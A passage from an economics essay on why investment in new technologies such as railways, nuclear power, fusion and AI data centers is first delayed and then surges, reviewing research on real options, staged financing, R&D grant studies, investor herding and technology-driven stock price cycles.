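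The effect of interest rates is less clear. McDonald and Siegel found that a higher rate lowers the threshold, because waiting for profits costs more. In Pindyck's 1990 paper, a higher rate raises it. Pindyck holds fixed the income that a company gives up by waiting, so a higher rate mainly makes a later construction bill smaller in today's money. Neither result includes the more familiar effect of low rates making distant profits worth more today. This theory alone therefore gives no simple reason to expect low rates to bring investment forward.

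Pindyck's 1992 paper applied similar reasoning to the nuclear plants that American utilities were building in late 1982. The average plant was expected to cost $1,435 per kilowatt of capacity, and a finished kilowatt was worth about $2,000. If the only uncertainty had been technical, utilities should have been willing to build at expected costs of up to $1,609 to $1,881. But regulations were changing unpredictably whether they built or not. Once Pindyck included this uncertainty, the limit fell to between $871 and $1,293, and the average plant was no longer worth continuing. The estimates are rough, since he inferred the regulatory uncertainty from only a few years of data. They still suggest that buyers can have good reason to stop paying for a technology that works, and they help explain why General Electric's fixed-price offer in 1963 had such a large effect.

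### Waiting to see what others do

Companies can also learn about demand from each other. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied firms that each have some private evidence and can watch who invests. A firm's investment shows the others what it believes but does not change their profits.

Suppose two battery companies serve different countries. A factory costs $1,000 million and returns $1,500 million if drivers everywhere want the new batteries, but nothing if they don't. Both outcomes are equally likely, and each company has a private survey that is right four times in five. A company with a favorable survey gains $200 million on average if it builds now. If it could count on the other company to build at once after a favorable survey, it would do better to wait and build only if the other did, gaining $280 million on average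 before the cost of the delay. But the other company can make the same calculation, and if both wait, neither learns what the other's survey found.

If waiting costs a tenth of the eventual profit, building and waiting are equally profitable when each company with a favorable survey has a 79 percent chance of building now. Such a company then earns $200 million on average, the same as if it could not see the other company. The cost of delay cancels out everything the companies could have gained by learning from each other.

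Having more companies does not solve the problem. Chamley and Gale found that beyond a certain point, extra firms only add to the number that delay. According to Ohio State University's lecture notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, when there are very many firms, almost none invest at first. Once a noticeable fraction have invested, the rest can work out what the private evidence shows, and investment either surges or collapses. A surge needs no new discovery, because the evidence already existed, scattered among firms that were watching each other.

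This could help explain why a coordinating event such as Netscape's sale of shares matters so much. The model is much worse at explaining the losses that followed. In the model, firms that can react quickly almost never build something unprofitable, and their usual mistake is to pass up a good investment. But British railway investors in the 1840s funded unprofitable lines on an enormous scale.

In Chamley and Gale's model, firms receive their evidence without having to do research. Kirpalani and Madsen (2023), in *Strategic investment evaluation*, let two firms choose how quickly to investigate a project as well as when to invest, so each can leave both the research and the first move to the other. They found several possible outcomes, which vary in how much research the firms do and how long they delay. The firms do best in total when they behave differently, but neither has an obvious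 reason to take the less profitable role.

### When the next investor may not come

Paying in stages also creates a problem, because the company has to find new money after every success. Suppose there is an even chance that, if the battery research succeeds, investors will be in a panic about something else and nobody will pay for the factory. If the project then ends, the average gain from the research falls from $40 million to $15 million. If the chance of finding the money is less than one in five, the research is no longer worth starting, even though the battery is as promising as before.

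The company could protect itself by raising the full $1,010 million at the beginning. In the model by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, however, investors cannot write a contract that covers every situation in which managers should return the money, and managers prefer to keep going. Nine times in ten, the managers would spend the money on a useless factory, and the investors would lose everything they gained by paying in stages.

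A company with a safer project can protect itself this way. Suppose the research succeeds nine times in ten and everything else is the same. Paying in stages gains $440 million on average if money for the factory is always available, but only $215 million if it is available half the time. Raising everything at the start gains $340 million in either case. The safe company can therefore raise all its money at the start, while the novel one has to raise it in stages. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant, which investors can pay for in full at the start, with a new kind of biofuel refinery that needs pilot tests.

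The model also explains how investors can reasonably stop funding a sound company. Very good startups always get money and very weak ones never do. For those in between, each investor's decision depends on what they expect the next investor to do. If investors expect the next funding round to fail, a larger company can offer less to buy the startup, because the startup has no alternative to selling. This makes the startup worth less, so it becomes reasonable not to fund it.

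A somewhat richer investor has the same problem, because each payment still has to make sense when it comes due. To avoid it, the investor would have to be able to keep paying indefinitely. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a startup that needs $5 million a year would need a backer willing to set aside $50 million. Large companies with their own profits, such as Alphabet, can do this.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude from this that extremely novel technologies may need "hot" financial markets to get through their early years. They also predict that when money is scarce, fewer startups will be funded, but those that are will receive more relative to what they spend, so they can go longer before raising money again.

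### How the explanations differ

All of these models can produce a long period of low investment followed by one of much higher investment, but each also makes a prediction the others do not.

| Reason for waiting | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Staged financing | Investors pay for cheap tests of unlikely ideas, and more readily when the outcome is more uncertain |
| Spillovers | Investors neglect cheap and promising tests if rivals can use the results |
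| Option value of waiting | A company with no rivals delays building a technology that works and would make a profit |
| Waiting for others | Firms with favorable evidence hold back, then invest together without any new discovery |
| Financing risk | Money for the most novel projects dries up in bad markets, even while their technology improves |

Fusion is the clearest match for financing risk, because its funding fell even as its experiments improved. The option value of waiting fits the nuclear utilities, because they already knew that reactors worked. But such matches are easy to find after the fact, and several reasons can apply to the same technology. Companies laying fiber in the 1990s could have had good reason to wait for better evidence of demand, but many hurried because their rivals were building.

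Only staged financing and spillovers depend on technical risk. The other three reasons can delay investment even when everyone agrees that a technology will work. A surge in investment may therefore mean that somebody has solved the technical problem, that demand has become clearer, that firms have stopped waiting for each other, or that money has become easier to raise.

### Investors who seek out technical risk

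Some investors seek out unproven technology, as Richard Burnes's firm did, and a few make a lot of money from it. In 1999 Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each invested $12.5 million in Google, when other search engines dominated the market and nobody could be sure that Google's method was good enough to displace them. Kerr and colleagues report that Sequoia's stake was worth more than $4 billion, or 320 times what the firm paid, by the time it sold in 2005.

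But specialists invest fairly small sums. In 2010 American venture firms put $22 billion into 2,749 companies, an average of $8 million each. The total was about 0.15 percent of US GDP, roughly a fiftieth of the share of its GDP that Britain put into railways in 1847. Some of that money went to companies whose technology already worked.

Specialists also invest in stages, because they cannot tell which of their investments will do best until they have paid for some tests. Kerr and colleagues found that about 55 percent of the American startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009 ended in a loss for their investors. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the investment, but these produced about half of total returns. At one successful venture firm, the scores that partners gave companies when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with the eventual returns.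 The partners were scoring only companies they had already decided to fund, so they may have been better at rejecting bad ideas than this suggests.

In the battery example, a specialist who could find projects with a one in five chance of success would gain $90 million on average by paying for the research, more than twice as much as an ordinary investor. But the same specialist would lose $710 million on average by paying for the factory at the start.

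Most of the tests that specialists pay for are cheap, so the small sums alone do not prove that specialists are cautious. Clean technology is better evidence because its tests required factories. After losing heavily on those tests, venture firms retreated to businesses where they could learn more before spending so much.

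## What happens when early research gets money

Venture firms retreated from clean technology after their tests went badly, but gas prices and credit changed in the same years, so the retreat does not show how much technical doubt matters on its own. Most case histories, including those of the telegraph and telecom booms, have the same problem. A less visible problem is that talented engineers are more likely both to build working prototypes and to impress investors, so money may follow prototypes even if investors never look at them.

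If a government gave research money to some companies at random, any later difference in private investment between those companies and the rest would have to come from that money. Governments seldom agree to this, so economists look for natural experiments, in which money is distributed almost at random because of a rule or an accident.

### A grant competition with a cutoff

Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, used the rules of the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which US agencies give research grants to small companies. The first grant, Phase 1, paid a company up to $150,000 to spend about nine months showing that an idea could work. Winners could then apply for a $1 million Phase 2 grant. The government took no shares in return.

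Howell's slides for the National Academies describe two earlier studies of the program that reached opposite conclusions. The economist Josh Lerner found that grant winners grew faster than similar firms, while Scott Wallsten found that the grants replaced money firms would have spent on research anyway. Neither could be sure what the winners would have done without a grant.

At the Department of Energy, officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and a separate office decided how many would win. Suppose ten firms enter a competition for solar-powered desalination, and the office makes two awards. The firm in second place gets $150,000 and the firm in third place gets nothing, although a slightly different budget could have moved the cutoff. One such pair would prove little, but Howell had data on 863 competitions from 1995 to 2013, with about ten applicants and fewer than two awards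 on average. Firms just above and just below the cutoff had similar records of patents and venture funding before they applied.

Winning raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10 percent to 19 percent. Howell's main estimates range from 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on how many ranks she included and how she allowed for rank. Winners also produced nearly three times as many patents within three years, but this estimate falls to about 1.6 times and becomes much less certain without some of her statistical controls. The share of firms that had ever sold a product rose from 52 to 63 percent. She could not date those sales, so some may have happened before the firms applied.

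Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, later obtained better data on sales by matching applicants to census records. The report found that a Phase 1 grant raised revenue by 15 percent and employment by 19 percent. The grant also raised the number of patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250 percent.

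The effect on venture capital was strongest where investors had least to go on.

| Firms | Increase in the chance of venture capital (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Under three years old | 17 |
| Three years or older | 9 |
| Under ten years old | 14 |
| Ten years or older | 5 |
| New technologies, such as solar and geothermal | 18 |
| Mature technologies, such as coal and natural gas | 7 |

Even so, about four in five winners had not raised venture capital when the data ended in 2014. Some had won only recently, some prototypes presumably failed, and a prototype that worked could still fail to sell.

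Investors had good reason not to pay for these tests themselves. The department gave its winners $0.62 billion over the period, counting both phases. Ten winners went public and 42 were bought by other companies, after an average of 8.6 years and at an estimated total value of $5.2 billion. An investor who wanted a return of 30 percent a year would have needed $0.62 billion × 1.3^8.6, or about $5.9 billion, which is more than the 52 companies were worth. After allowing for winners that would probably succeed later, Howell calculated that the investor would still have needed 46 percent of every company. Few founders would give up that much for $150,000. The calculation somewhat understates the return on the first grants, because it includes the cost of the second ones, which achieved much less.

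### Prototypes or prestige

A grant might attract investors because it paid for a prototype, or because winning a government competition impressed them. Only the first explanation would show that doubts about the technology had been holding investors back. Howell concluded that prototypes mattered more, and she kept that view in the published version, *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017).

Howell's main evidence is that the officials' rankings did not predict success. Winners were more likely than losers to get venture capital, but within each group a firm's rank made little difference. A sensible investor would therefore learn little from an award based on those rankings. Nearly all of the roughly thirty investors Howell interviewed said they learned little from the award itself. Matthew Nordan of the venture firm Venrock called the grants "completely immaterial" unless they gave a company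 time to prove its concept.

One winner, Oscilla Power, was developing a generator driven by ocean waves. It received a grant in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines, and raised $1.6 million from venture investors that November. Its chief executive said the testing had helped but the prestige had not.

The Phase 2 grants are harder to interpret. They brought more money and a second official endorsement, but had no measurable effect on venture funding. Howell takes this as evidence against the idea that grants help firms by giving them prestige, and against the idea that any extra cash would have worked as well as a prototype. But 37 percent of Phase 1 winners, including many of the most attractive companies, never applied for Phase 2. Of these firms, 19 percent raised venture capital within two years of their first grant, compared with 8 or 9 percent of those that applied. The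 larger grants may have done little because the firms that could win over investors with a prototype had already done so.

Two other studies attribute their results to the prestige of official approval. Fremeth, Islam and Marcus compared clean-energy startups that had won prestigious research grants with similar startups that had not, and found the winners 12 percent more likely to get venture capital. *Biomedical Academic Entrepreneurship Through the SBIR Program* (Toole and Czarnitzki, 2005) found that biomedical firms that completed Phase 2 were also more likely to get venture capital. But the grant winners may have had better technology than the comparison group, and a company that has completed Phase 2 has research results to show investors as well as a government endorsement.

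A European Union program allowed a more direct test of whether the money or the prestige helped companies. It was modeled on the American grants for small companies, but gave some applicants a certificate of quality without any money. Santoleri et al., in *The effects of R&D grants*, used a similar cutoff and found that the grants improved companies' results, while the certificates alone did not. Grant winners also became more likely to raise private equity, according to the slides for the same project, *The causal effects of R&D grants*. The certificate result is the best evidence that prestige was not the main cause of the gains. It does not prove that the firms spent the money on prototypes, and the US government did not check how its own winners spent theirs.

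Paying for a test does not always bring investors. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a review of her own research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell describes Air Force competitions run under the same program. When the Air Force specified exactly what it wanted, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, winning had no measurable effect on venture funding. When it let firms propose their own ideas, winning increased their chances of getting venture funding. One likely reason is that a firm choosing its own project can test something that private customers also want.

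### Startups funded in hot markets

In the grant studies, the supply of private money is roughly constant, and what a company can show investors changes. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, studied changes in the supply of money instead. They followed 12,285 American startups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2004, and recorded what had happened to each by the end of 2010. They counted the market as hot for a startup if many others received their first venture money in the same quarter.

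| | First funded in busy quarters | First funded in quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on going public | $376 million | $200 million |
| Citations per patent, for those that went public | 8.4 | 5.5 |

These are simple averages, and the internet boom affects them heavily. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf then adjusted for industry, location and other differences. They compared startups first funded in a calendar quarter busier than 75 percent of the others with startups first funded in one busier than only 25 percent. Startups from the busier quarter had a 35 percent chance of failing, compared with 20 percent for those from the quieter one, but those that went public were worth $54 million more. When they left out companies first funded from 1998 to 2000, the link between busy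 quarters and failure was less than half as strong, while the link with value hardly changed.

The pattern suggests that investors were backing riskier ideas, since carelessness alone should have made the successes worse too. Many of the same people invested in both kinds of market, and the most experienced profited most from changing their behavior. Less experienced investors also had more failures in hot markets, but their successes were no larger.

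The riskier ideas may have come first and attracted the money. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the money that buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier to isolate increases in venture investment that new inventions had probably not caused. Buyout funds buy established companies and rarely invest in new inventions. But pension funds and university endowments often decide together how much to put into buyout and venture funds, so venture funds tend to have more to invest when buyout funds raise a lot. With this method, the pattern became stronger. The method assumes that whatever filled the buyout funds did not also make investors more willing to take risks up to two years later. A long period of optimism could do both, so the evidence is good but less secure than evidence from a cutoff in a grant competition.

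Plentiful money therefore seems to make investors accept less proof. Howell's results support this, since winning a grant helped less when venture firms were making more deals. When the number of deals rose by a typical amount (one standard deviation), the grant's effect on the chance of funding fell by 5.3 percentage points, more than half its average size. The pattern is uneven, though, because the effect was weakest from 2000 to 2004, which included the collapse of the internet boom, when a prototype should have been especially valuable.

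### Cheaper first trials

In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power and storage over the internet. Until then, a new web company had to buy enough servers for the customers it hoped to attract. Now it could rent a few and add more if customers came. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) treats this as a natural experiment, because cloud computing helped software firms and online shops but did little for companies developing drugs or semiconductors. It compares the two groups before and after 2006, using 8,961 startups that first received venture money between 2002 and 2010.

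In the industries that benefited, first investments became 15 to 27 percent smaller relative to those in other industries. The number of startups receiving a first investment rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, while in the other industries it rose from about 350 to 450. Investors chose younger and less experienced founders, took fewer seats on company boards, and more often declined to invest again. More of the startups failed, but those that raised a second round had increased in value by 15 to 20 percent more than comparable companies.

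Suppose a startup will be worth $30 million if its first trial succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the trial costs $4 million, investors need at least a 13 percent chance of success. If it costs $2 million, they need only 7 percent. The lower cost makes ideas with odds between 7 and 13 percent worth trying, even though nobody has learned anything new about them. Most of these ideas fail, but when one succeeds, the company's value rises more because success was less expected.

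By the third year, surviving startups had raised as much in total as they would have before cloud computing. Cloud computing let investors delay the expensive part of building a large web company until they knew more, as models of staged financing predict, but it did not reduce the total cost. This also shows that investors can come in earlier, even if technical risk stays the same, when it becomes cheaper to test whether an idea works.

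The study ruled out some rival explanations. Leaving out 2009, the worst year of the financial crisis for venture investment, made no real difference to the results, and neither did leaving out companies that made phone apps. But many of these trials tested whether the software would attract customers rather than whether it could work, so the findings are as much about market risk as technical risk. Money for energy, drugs and other fields with slow, expensive tests did not fall, but those fields received a smaller share of the total.

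### Public research and private money

Governments also pay for research that is much further from a product. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) measured how companies used research funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each institute funds applications in order of their scores until its budget runs out. By luck, some fields have more applications just above the funding cutoff than just below it, so they receive more money than expected. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to compare patenting across fields from 1980 to 2012.

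An extra $10 million of public money led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure allows for research that companies might have dropped because the government was paying for it. Half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant to address. A company that paid for such research would have had trouble predicting who would benefit, let alone charging them, which supports the spillover explanation for why private investors leave early research to others. However, patents do not always lead to products, and the study did not measure how much companies invested in using the research.

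Rezaei and Yao (2025), in *Venture Capital Response to Government-Funded Basic Science*, measured how private investment responded to the BRAIN Initiative, a program to map the activity of the human brain that President Barack Obama announced in 2013. The government had spent more than $4.8 billion on it by 2022. After the announcement, startups working on brain technology became more likely to get venture capital than similar startups in other fields. Their funding rounds were 21 to 50 percent larger, and their valuations were 23 to 41 percent higher. Rezaei and Yao estimate that each public dollar brought in $1.10 of venture capital, and they attribute the increase to a fall in technical uncertainty.

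That explanation is plausible, since startups with closer links to the funded research got better terms. But investors reacted soon after the announcement, before most of the research was done, so they were responding to an expected fall in technical risk, and perhaps also to the publicity. The government had also chosen the field deliberately. Rezaei and Yao found no unusual growth in venture investment in the field before 2013, and drug companies had been cutting their neuroscience research. The two researchers still cannot rule out the effect of other advances around the same time, though their results hold without startups that use AI.

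Evidence on spillovers from the small-business grants is mixed. Howell (2014) found no increase in later inventors' citations of the winners' patents, and inferred that other firms had learned little from them. *America's Seed Fund* (Cohen et al., 2026), a review of the same program, concludes that Energy Department awards can stimulate related innovation at other companies.

Howell and four colleagues studied researchers at 22 American universities whose fields suffered sudden cuts in federal funding. The cuts nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech startup but doubled the chance of being named as an inventor on a patent. Some researchers had turned to companies for money, and those companies had an interest in keeping the results for themselves.

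### How much of the delay this explains

None of these studies measured delay in years, so we cannot tell from them what percentage of the delay technical doubt explains. If investors were waiting for proof, Howell's results show that they acted on it quickly. A grant that let a small company test its idea raised its chance of venture funding by roughly nine percentage points, of which about six came within one year and more than seven within two.

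Technical doubt therefore explains low investment before a demonstration better than it explains a long wait afterwards. It could account for a gap of a year or two, plus the time needed to plan a large project. It does not explain well the fifteen years between Rainhill and the railway mania, or the nine years between the first American nuclear power station and the rush of reactor orders.

The supply of money also has a large effect, mainly by changing how much proof investors require. This makes it hard to say how much of the delay each of the two causes explains. Investors may insist on a prototype when money is scarce that they would not need to see when it is plentiful. Fusion funding, for example, fell after 2022 even though the experiments were improving.

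These findings apply only partly to railways and data centers. Howell's companies had a median age of six years, and the grant's effect on patents was close to zero for firms more than two years old. Amazon and Alphabet can pay out of profits for a test a thousand times as expensive, so a lack of money for prototypes has not held them back. Railway investors in 1845 were not waiting for a prototype either. The studies explain how an unproven idea gets its first few million dollars, which happens long before a build-out starts.

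The evidence on hot markets probably applies better, at least to companies that depend on outside investors, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But it is about the choice between safer and riskier startups, whereas a build-out mostly repeats one design. No one has found a natural experiment on the scale of a build-out. The closest is the comparison of electric lighting in London and Cleveland, which covers only two places.

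## Why the money then comes all at once

British railway investment rose ninefold between 1843 and 1847, and paid for many lines that never had enough traffic. If every investor responded separately to new evidence, as those in Howell's study seem to have done, spending on a new technology would rise gradually as more investors became convinced. Chamley and Gale's model, in which firms wait to see what others do, can produce a surge, but its firms rarely build anything unprofitable. Several explanations that also try to account for the overbuilding begin with share prices, because a company with expensive shares can easily raise money.

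### A technology on trial

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, Pástor and Veronesi (2009) built the best-known model in which prices soar and collapse even though every investor is rational. In the model, an economy uses an old technology and earns about 12 percent a year on its capital. Then a new technology is invented that could raise or lower that return. The best guess is that it will make no difference, and there is about a two in three chance that the true effect is within four percentage points of zero. Converting the whole economy to the new technology would use up 10 percent of its capital and would be irreversible.

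Converting at once would add risk without any expected gain, but a small trial costs nothing in the model and might reveal a large gain. A few small companies therefore adopt the technology while everyone else watches their profits. Pástor and Veronesi compare this trial to dating before marriage.

After eight years the economy has to decide. It converts if the estimated gain in yearly return is at least

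−ln(1 − c) / A + ½(g − 1)As²

where c is the share of capital lost in converting, g measures how much people dislike risk, s is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and A is about three less than the number of years left to use the technology. In the main version c is 0.1, g is 4, A is about 18 and s is about 3.5 percentage points. The threshold is then 3.9 percentage points, of which only 0.6 covers the cost of converting. The other 3.3 compensate people for the risk. Only about 2 percent of new technologies get that far.

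This threshold can explain a sudden change in investment. Pástor and Veronesi also describe a version with many competing companies, in which a technology becomes more productive as more of them use it. If this benefit is the right size, either every company adopts the technology or none does, so a small improvement in the evidence can lead the whole economy to adopt it.

### Why rational prices could rise and then fall

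While only a few small companies use the technology, its failure would hardly affect an investor who owns many other things. Investors therefore do not demand a higher return for this risk, and the uncertainty can even make the shares more valuable. In an example from Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out*, a share pays a dividend of $1 and investors want a return of 10 percent a year. If the dividend is certain to grow by 5 percent a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent, the average is the same but the share is worth $55.56, because fast growth adds far more value than slow growth removes. The price is also sensitive to these odds. If the chance of fast growth falls from 50 to 40 percent, the share is worth $46.67.

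As a technology becomes likely to spread through the whole economy, investors can no longer avoid its risk by owning shares in other companies, because those companies will soon depend on it too. Investors therefore demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Suppose they expect a share to pay $100 in ten years and want 5 percent a year, so it is worth $61 today. Good news raises the expected payment to $150 and the price to $92. More good news raises the expected payment to $160 but also makes adoption nearly certain, so investors now want 10 percent a year and the price falls to $62.

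Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of their model economy. In a version meant to resemble the internet, the value of the new companies grew fivefold, on average, before falling by half in the histories that ended in adoption.

Investors in the model could not have profited from knowing about this pattern. In the main version, only around 1,000 of the 50,000 simulated histories ended in adoption, each after a long run of unexpectedly good profits. So a historian who studies only successful revolutions will keep finding the same rise and fall, but an investor in the fifth year could not tell whether the technology would be adopted. Across all 50,000 histories, investors earned on average the return they had expected.

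### American railroads and the internet

To test the model on the internet, Pástor and Veronesi compared the Nasdaq index with the shares on two older American exchanges from 1992 to 2005. They measured the Nasdaq's beta, which is the percentage it typically moved when shares on the older exchanges moved by 1 percent. As the model predicts, the beta doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. Prices in both markets became much more volatile and reached their lowest point in October 2002. US productivity growth then rose from about 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004.

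Pástor and Veronesi conclude that the economy had adopted the internet by 2002. They infer this date largely from share prices, so the real test is whether shares became more volatile and more likely to fall together at the same time as productivity growth sped up, which is roughly what happened. An ordinary panic could also explain the changes in share prices, but not the faster productivity growth.

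Pástor and Veronesi tested the theory on American railroads from 1830 to 1861. The beta of railroad shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares fell 58 percent and other shares fell 34 percent. Pástor and Veronesi date adoption to about 1857, soon after the first railroad bridge across the Mississippi opened. The data are thin, since no month before 1848 has usable returns for more than five railroads. A banking panic also struck in 1857, though railroad shares had been falling for four years by then. Campbell and Turner found little support for the theory in British railway shares.

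The model is least helpful in explaining when the money comes. Americans had about $300 million invested in railroads in 1850 and $1,150 million in 1860, and track-laying slowed after 1856. US telecom spending peaked in 2000. In both cases, much of the building came before the date when, according to the model, the technology was adopted across the economy. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge that their model "fails to predict the large amount of investment" in technological revolutions, because its investors put only a negligible sum into the trial. They add that irrational behavior may be part of the explanation.

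### The model without a fixed decision date

The fall in prices may also depend on a simplification. In the main version of Pástor and Veronesi's model, the economy can adopt the technology only on one date, set in advance. They also solved a more realistic version, in which adoption can happen at any time, and reported that it behaved in much the same way. But for that version they showed only the ratio of share prices to the companies' capital. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with Pástor and Veronesi's code and found that share prices in the more realistic version rise steadily until adoption. The ratio falls because capital grows faster than prices.

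The fixed date matters because a small difference in how the technology performs can then make a large difference to share prices. On Pástor and Veronesi's figures, shares in the new companies are worth about 80 percent less if the technology barely passes the test than if it barely fails. Just before the deadline, a little good news about the technology can therefore change the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption and destroy most of a share's value. If the economy can choose when to adopt, the same news only brings the expected date somewhat closer. The extra risk then affects the price gradually, and rising profits outweigh it. Gutierrez and Ready tried sixteen combinations of assumptions, and prices rose and fell in all sixteen with a fixed date but in none with a free choice of date. With a free choice, the pattern appeared only under assumptions that the two economists consider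 implausible, such as profits that return to normal extremely fast.

They also looked for a period when share prices fell while profits were still improving, which is the model's most distinctive prediction. In the internet crash, profits fell sharply along with share prices among the Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales. For companies held by five large AI funds, profits and prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Many firms were already using AI by then, so under the theory good news should have started to push prices down.

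Their data end before the sell-off of late 2026, which fits the theory a little better, since prices fell while cloud revenue was growing fast. But Meta's operating profit had dropped by 37 percent, and a few weeks of prices are too little evidence to test the theory. For now, Pástor and Veronesi's work explains why shares in an uncertain technology are expensive much better than why they crash.

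### Races for a single prize

Companies may also overspend because they fear losing to each other. Suppose two companies can each build a network for $6 billion. The one that wins the market gains $10 billion, and the other loses $4 billion of its existing business. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows what one company gains or loses on average, in billions of dollars.

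| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not build | 0 | −4 |
| Company builds | +4 | −3 |

The company is better off building whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore build, spend $12 billion on a $10 billion prize, and expect to lose $3 billion each. Each manager is acting sensibly, and the companies could avoid the loss only through an agreement, which competition law might forbid.

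Technical doubt keeps this race from starting. Suppose the network might not work, and that if it fails, the builders waste their money but nobody loses existing business. If the chance of success is 50 percent, even a company without a rival would lose $1 billion on average by building, so neither company builds. One company builds once the chance exceeds 60 percent, and the other has to follow once it exceeds about 86 percent. As the odds improve smoothly, total spending therefore jumps from nothing to $6 billion and then to $12 billion. A demonstration that raised the odds from 50 to 90 percent would trigger the whole $12 billion at once.

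This is the simplest explanation of why a surge would follow a demonstration and then go too far. It depends on how much the loser stands to lose. If that were less than $2 billion, the second company would stay out. Alphabet had a very profitable search business to protect when ChatGPT appeared, and established British railways in the 1840s built some lines mainly to keep rivals out of their territory. New fiber companies in the 1990s had no old business to defend, but they could still gamble because they had borrowed so much of their money that lenders would bear much of the loss.

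Many technologies also have more than one winner. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have all increased their cloud revenue quickly at the same time, which would not happen if only one company could win. They may believe that AGI would have only one winner, but their spending alone does not show that they do.

### Herding and disagreement

Investors can also put in too much money because they copy each other. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992), describes how this can happen among sensible people. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to pay for a fiber line. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, and each investor has a private survey of demand that is right four times in five. Each can see what earlier investors did, but not those investors' surveys. An investor whose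 evidence is evenly balanced follows their own survey.

If the first two investors build, the third can work out that both had favorable surveys. Even if the third's own survey is unfavorable, the evidence is two to one in favor, so the third builds too. Because the third would have built either way, the fourth learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice. Every later investor also builds, whatever their survey results. If demand is actually weak, there is about a 6 percent chance that they will all end up building anyway.

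Since the whole herd is relying on two surveys, a single reliable public report can stop it. This fits how quickly enthusiasm sometimes disappears. The theory suits construction better than share prices, though, because a popular share becomes more expensive, which gives a doubtful investor a reason not to follow the crowd.

Investors can push up prices without copying each other if they disagree about what a share is worth. Suppose half think it is worth $150 and half think $50. Pessimists who own no shares can lower the price only by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. If they cannot borrow shares, the optimists may set the price at $150. The price can go even higher if some buyers expect to resell later to someone more optimistic. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson linked the internet crash to the end of rules that had stopped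 company insiders from selling. The insiders' sales brought less optimistic owners into the market.

Haddad and co-authors found in 2022 that investors overvalue innovation during booms, and traced this to disagreement among investors. Disagreement explains overpricing and heavy trading well, but it does not explain why so many people become optimistic at the same moment. Explaining that still requires something like a demonstration or a coordinating event.

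### Perez's installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez sees this sequence as a recurring pattern in history. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) describes five revolutions since the 1770s, based in turn on mechanized industry, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and information technology. When older industries mature and earn less, financiers look for something new. According to Technology Magazine's *What Is Carlota Perez’s Deployment Framework?* (2026), speculation then pays for the new infrastructure during an installation period. A crash and a political crisis lead governments to regulate finance and direct it toward more useful purposes. In the deployment period that follows, the technology spreads and growth is broad and stable. The whole cycle takes 50 to 60 years.

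Perez's scheme usefully emphasizes the money left over from mature industries, which could help explain why so much is available at once. But it rests on only five cases, and their dates are flexible. The information technology revolution began in the 1970s, so by the scheme it should be nearly over. Instead it had crashes in 2000 and 2008, with no obvious golden age after either. A 2022 piece in Perez's list of *Articles and Blogs* gives six reasons why the installation period has lasted so long, chiefly China and a financial system cut off from production.

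AI makes the dating harder. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) recalls Perez telling him that AI continues the present revolution rather than starting a sixth. Perez (2024) makes the same case in *What Is AI's Place in History?*. If she is right, the AI boom is either very late in installation, with a crash still to come, or early in deployment, when speculation should have calmed down. If she is wrong, a new cycle has begun and the crash could be decades away. The scheme fits all three possibilities, so it is not much help in forecasting.

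### Overvaluation that leaves something behind

*Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2025, revised July 2026) makes a more precise argument similar to Perez's view that speculation pays for useful infrastructure. In the model, a data center that does employees' work shifts income from workers to its owners. The owners save more as they become richer, and the extra saving lowers the interest rate in the long run. Investors then accept a lower return, so the economy can support more data centers. This process sustains itself once the number of data centers passes a threshold, but until then rational investors will not pay for the ones needed to start it.

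A mistake can get the economy over this threshold. Suppose investors wrongly believe that AI capital earns an extra 4 percent a year. They pay more for it, companies build more, and experience gradually corrects the belief. Caballero assumes that after t years the belief has shrunk to

x₀ / (1 + ht)

where x₀ is the original belief and h is the initial speed of learning. If h is 0.25, the 4 percent shrinks to 2 percent after four years and 1 percent after twelve. If companies have built enough by the time the belief becomes too weak to support the boom, prices fall but the larger economy remains. If they have not, prices crash and the economy slowly returns to where it began. Wages never fall below their starting level in either case, while investors bear the losses.

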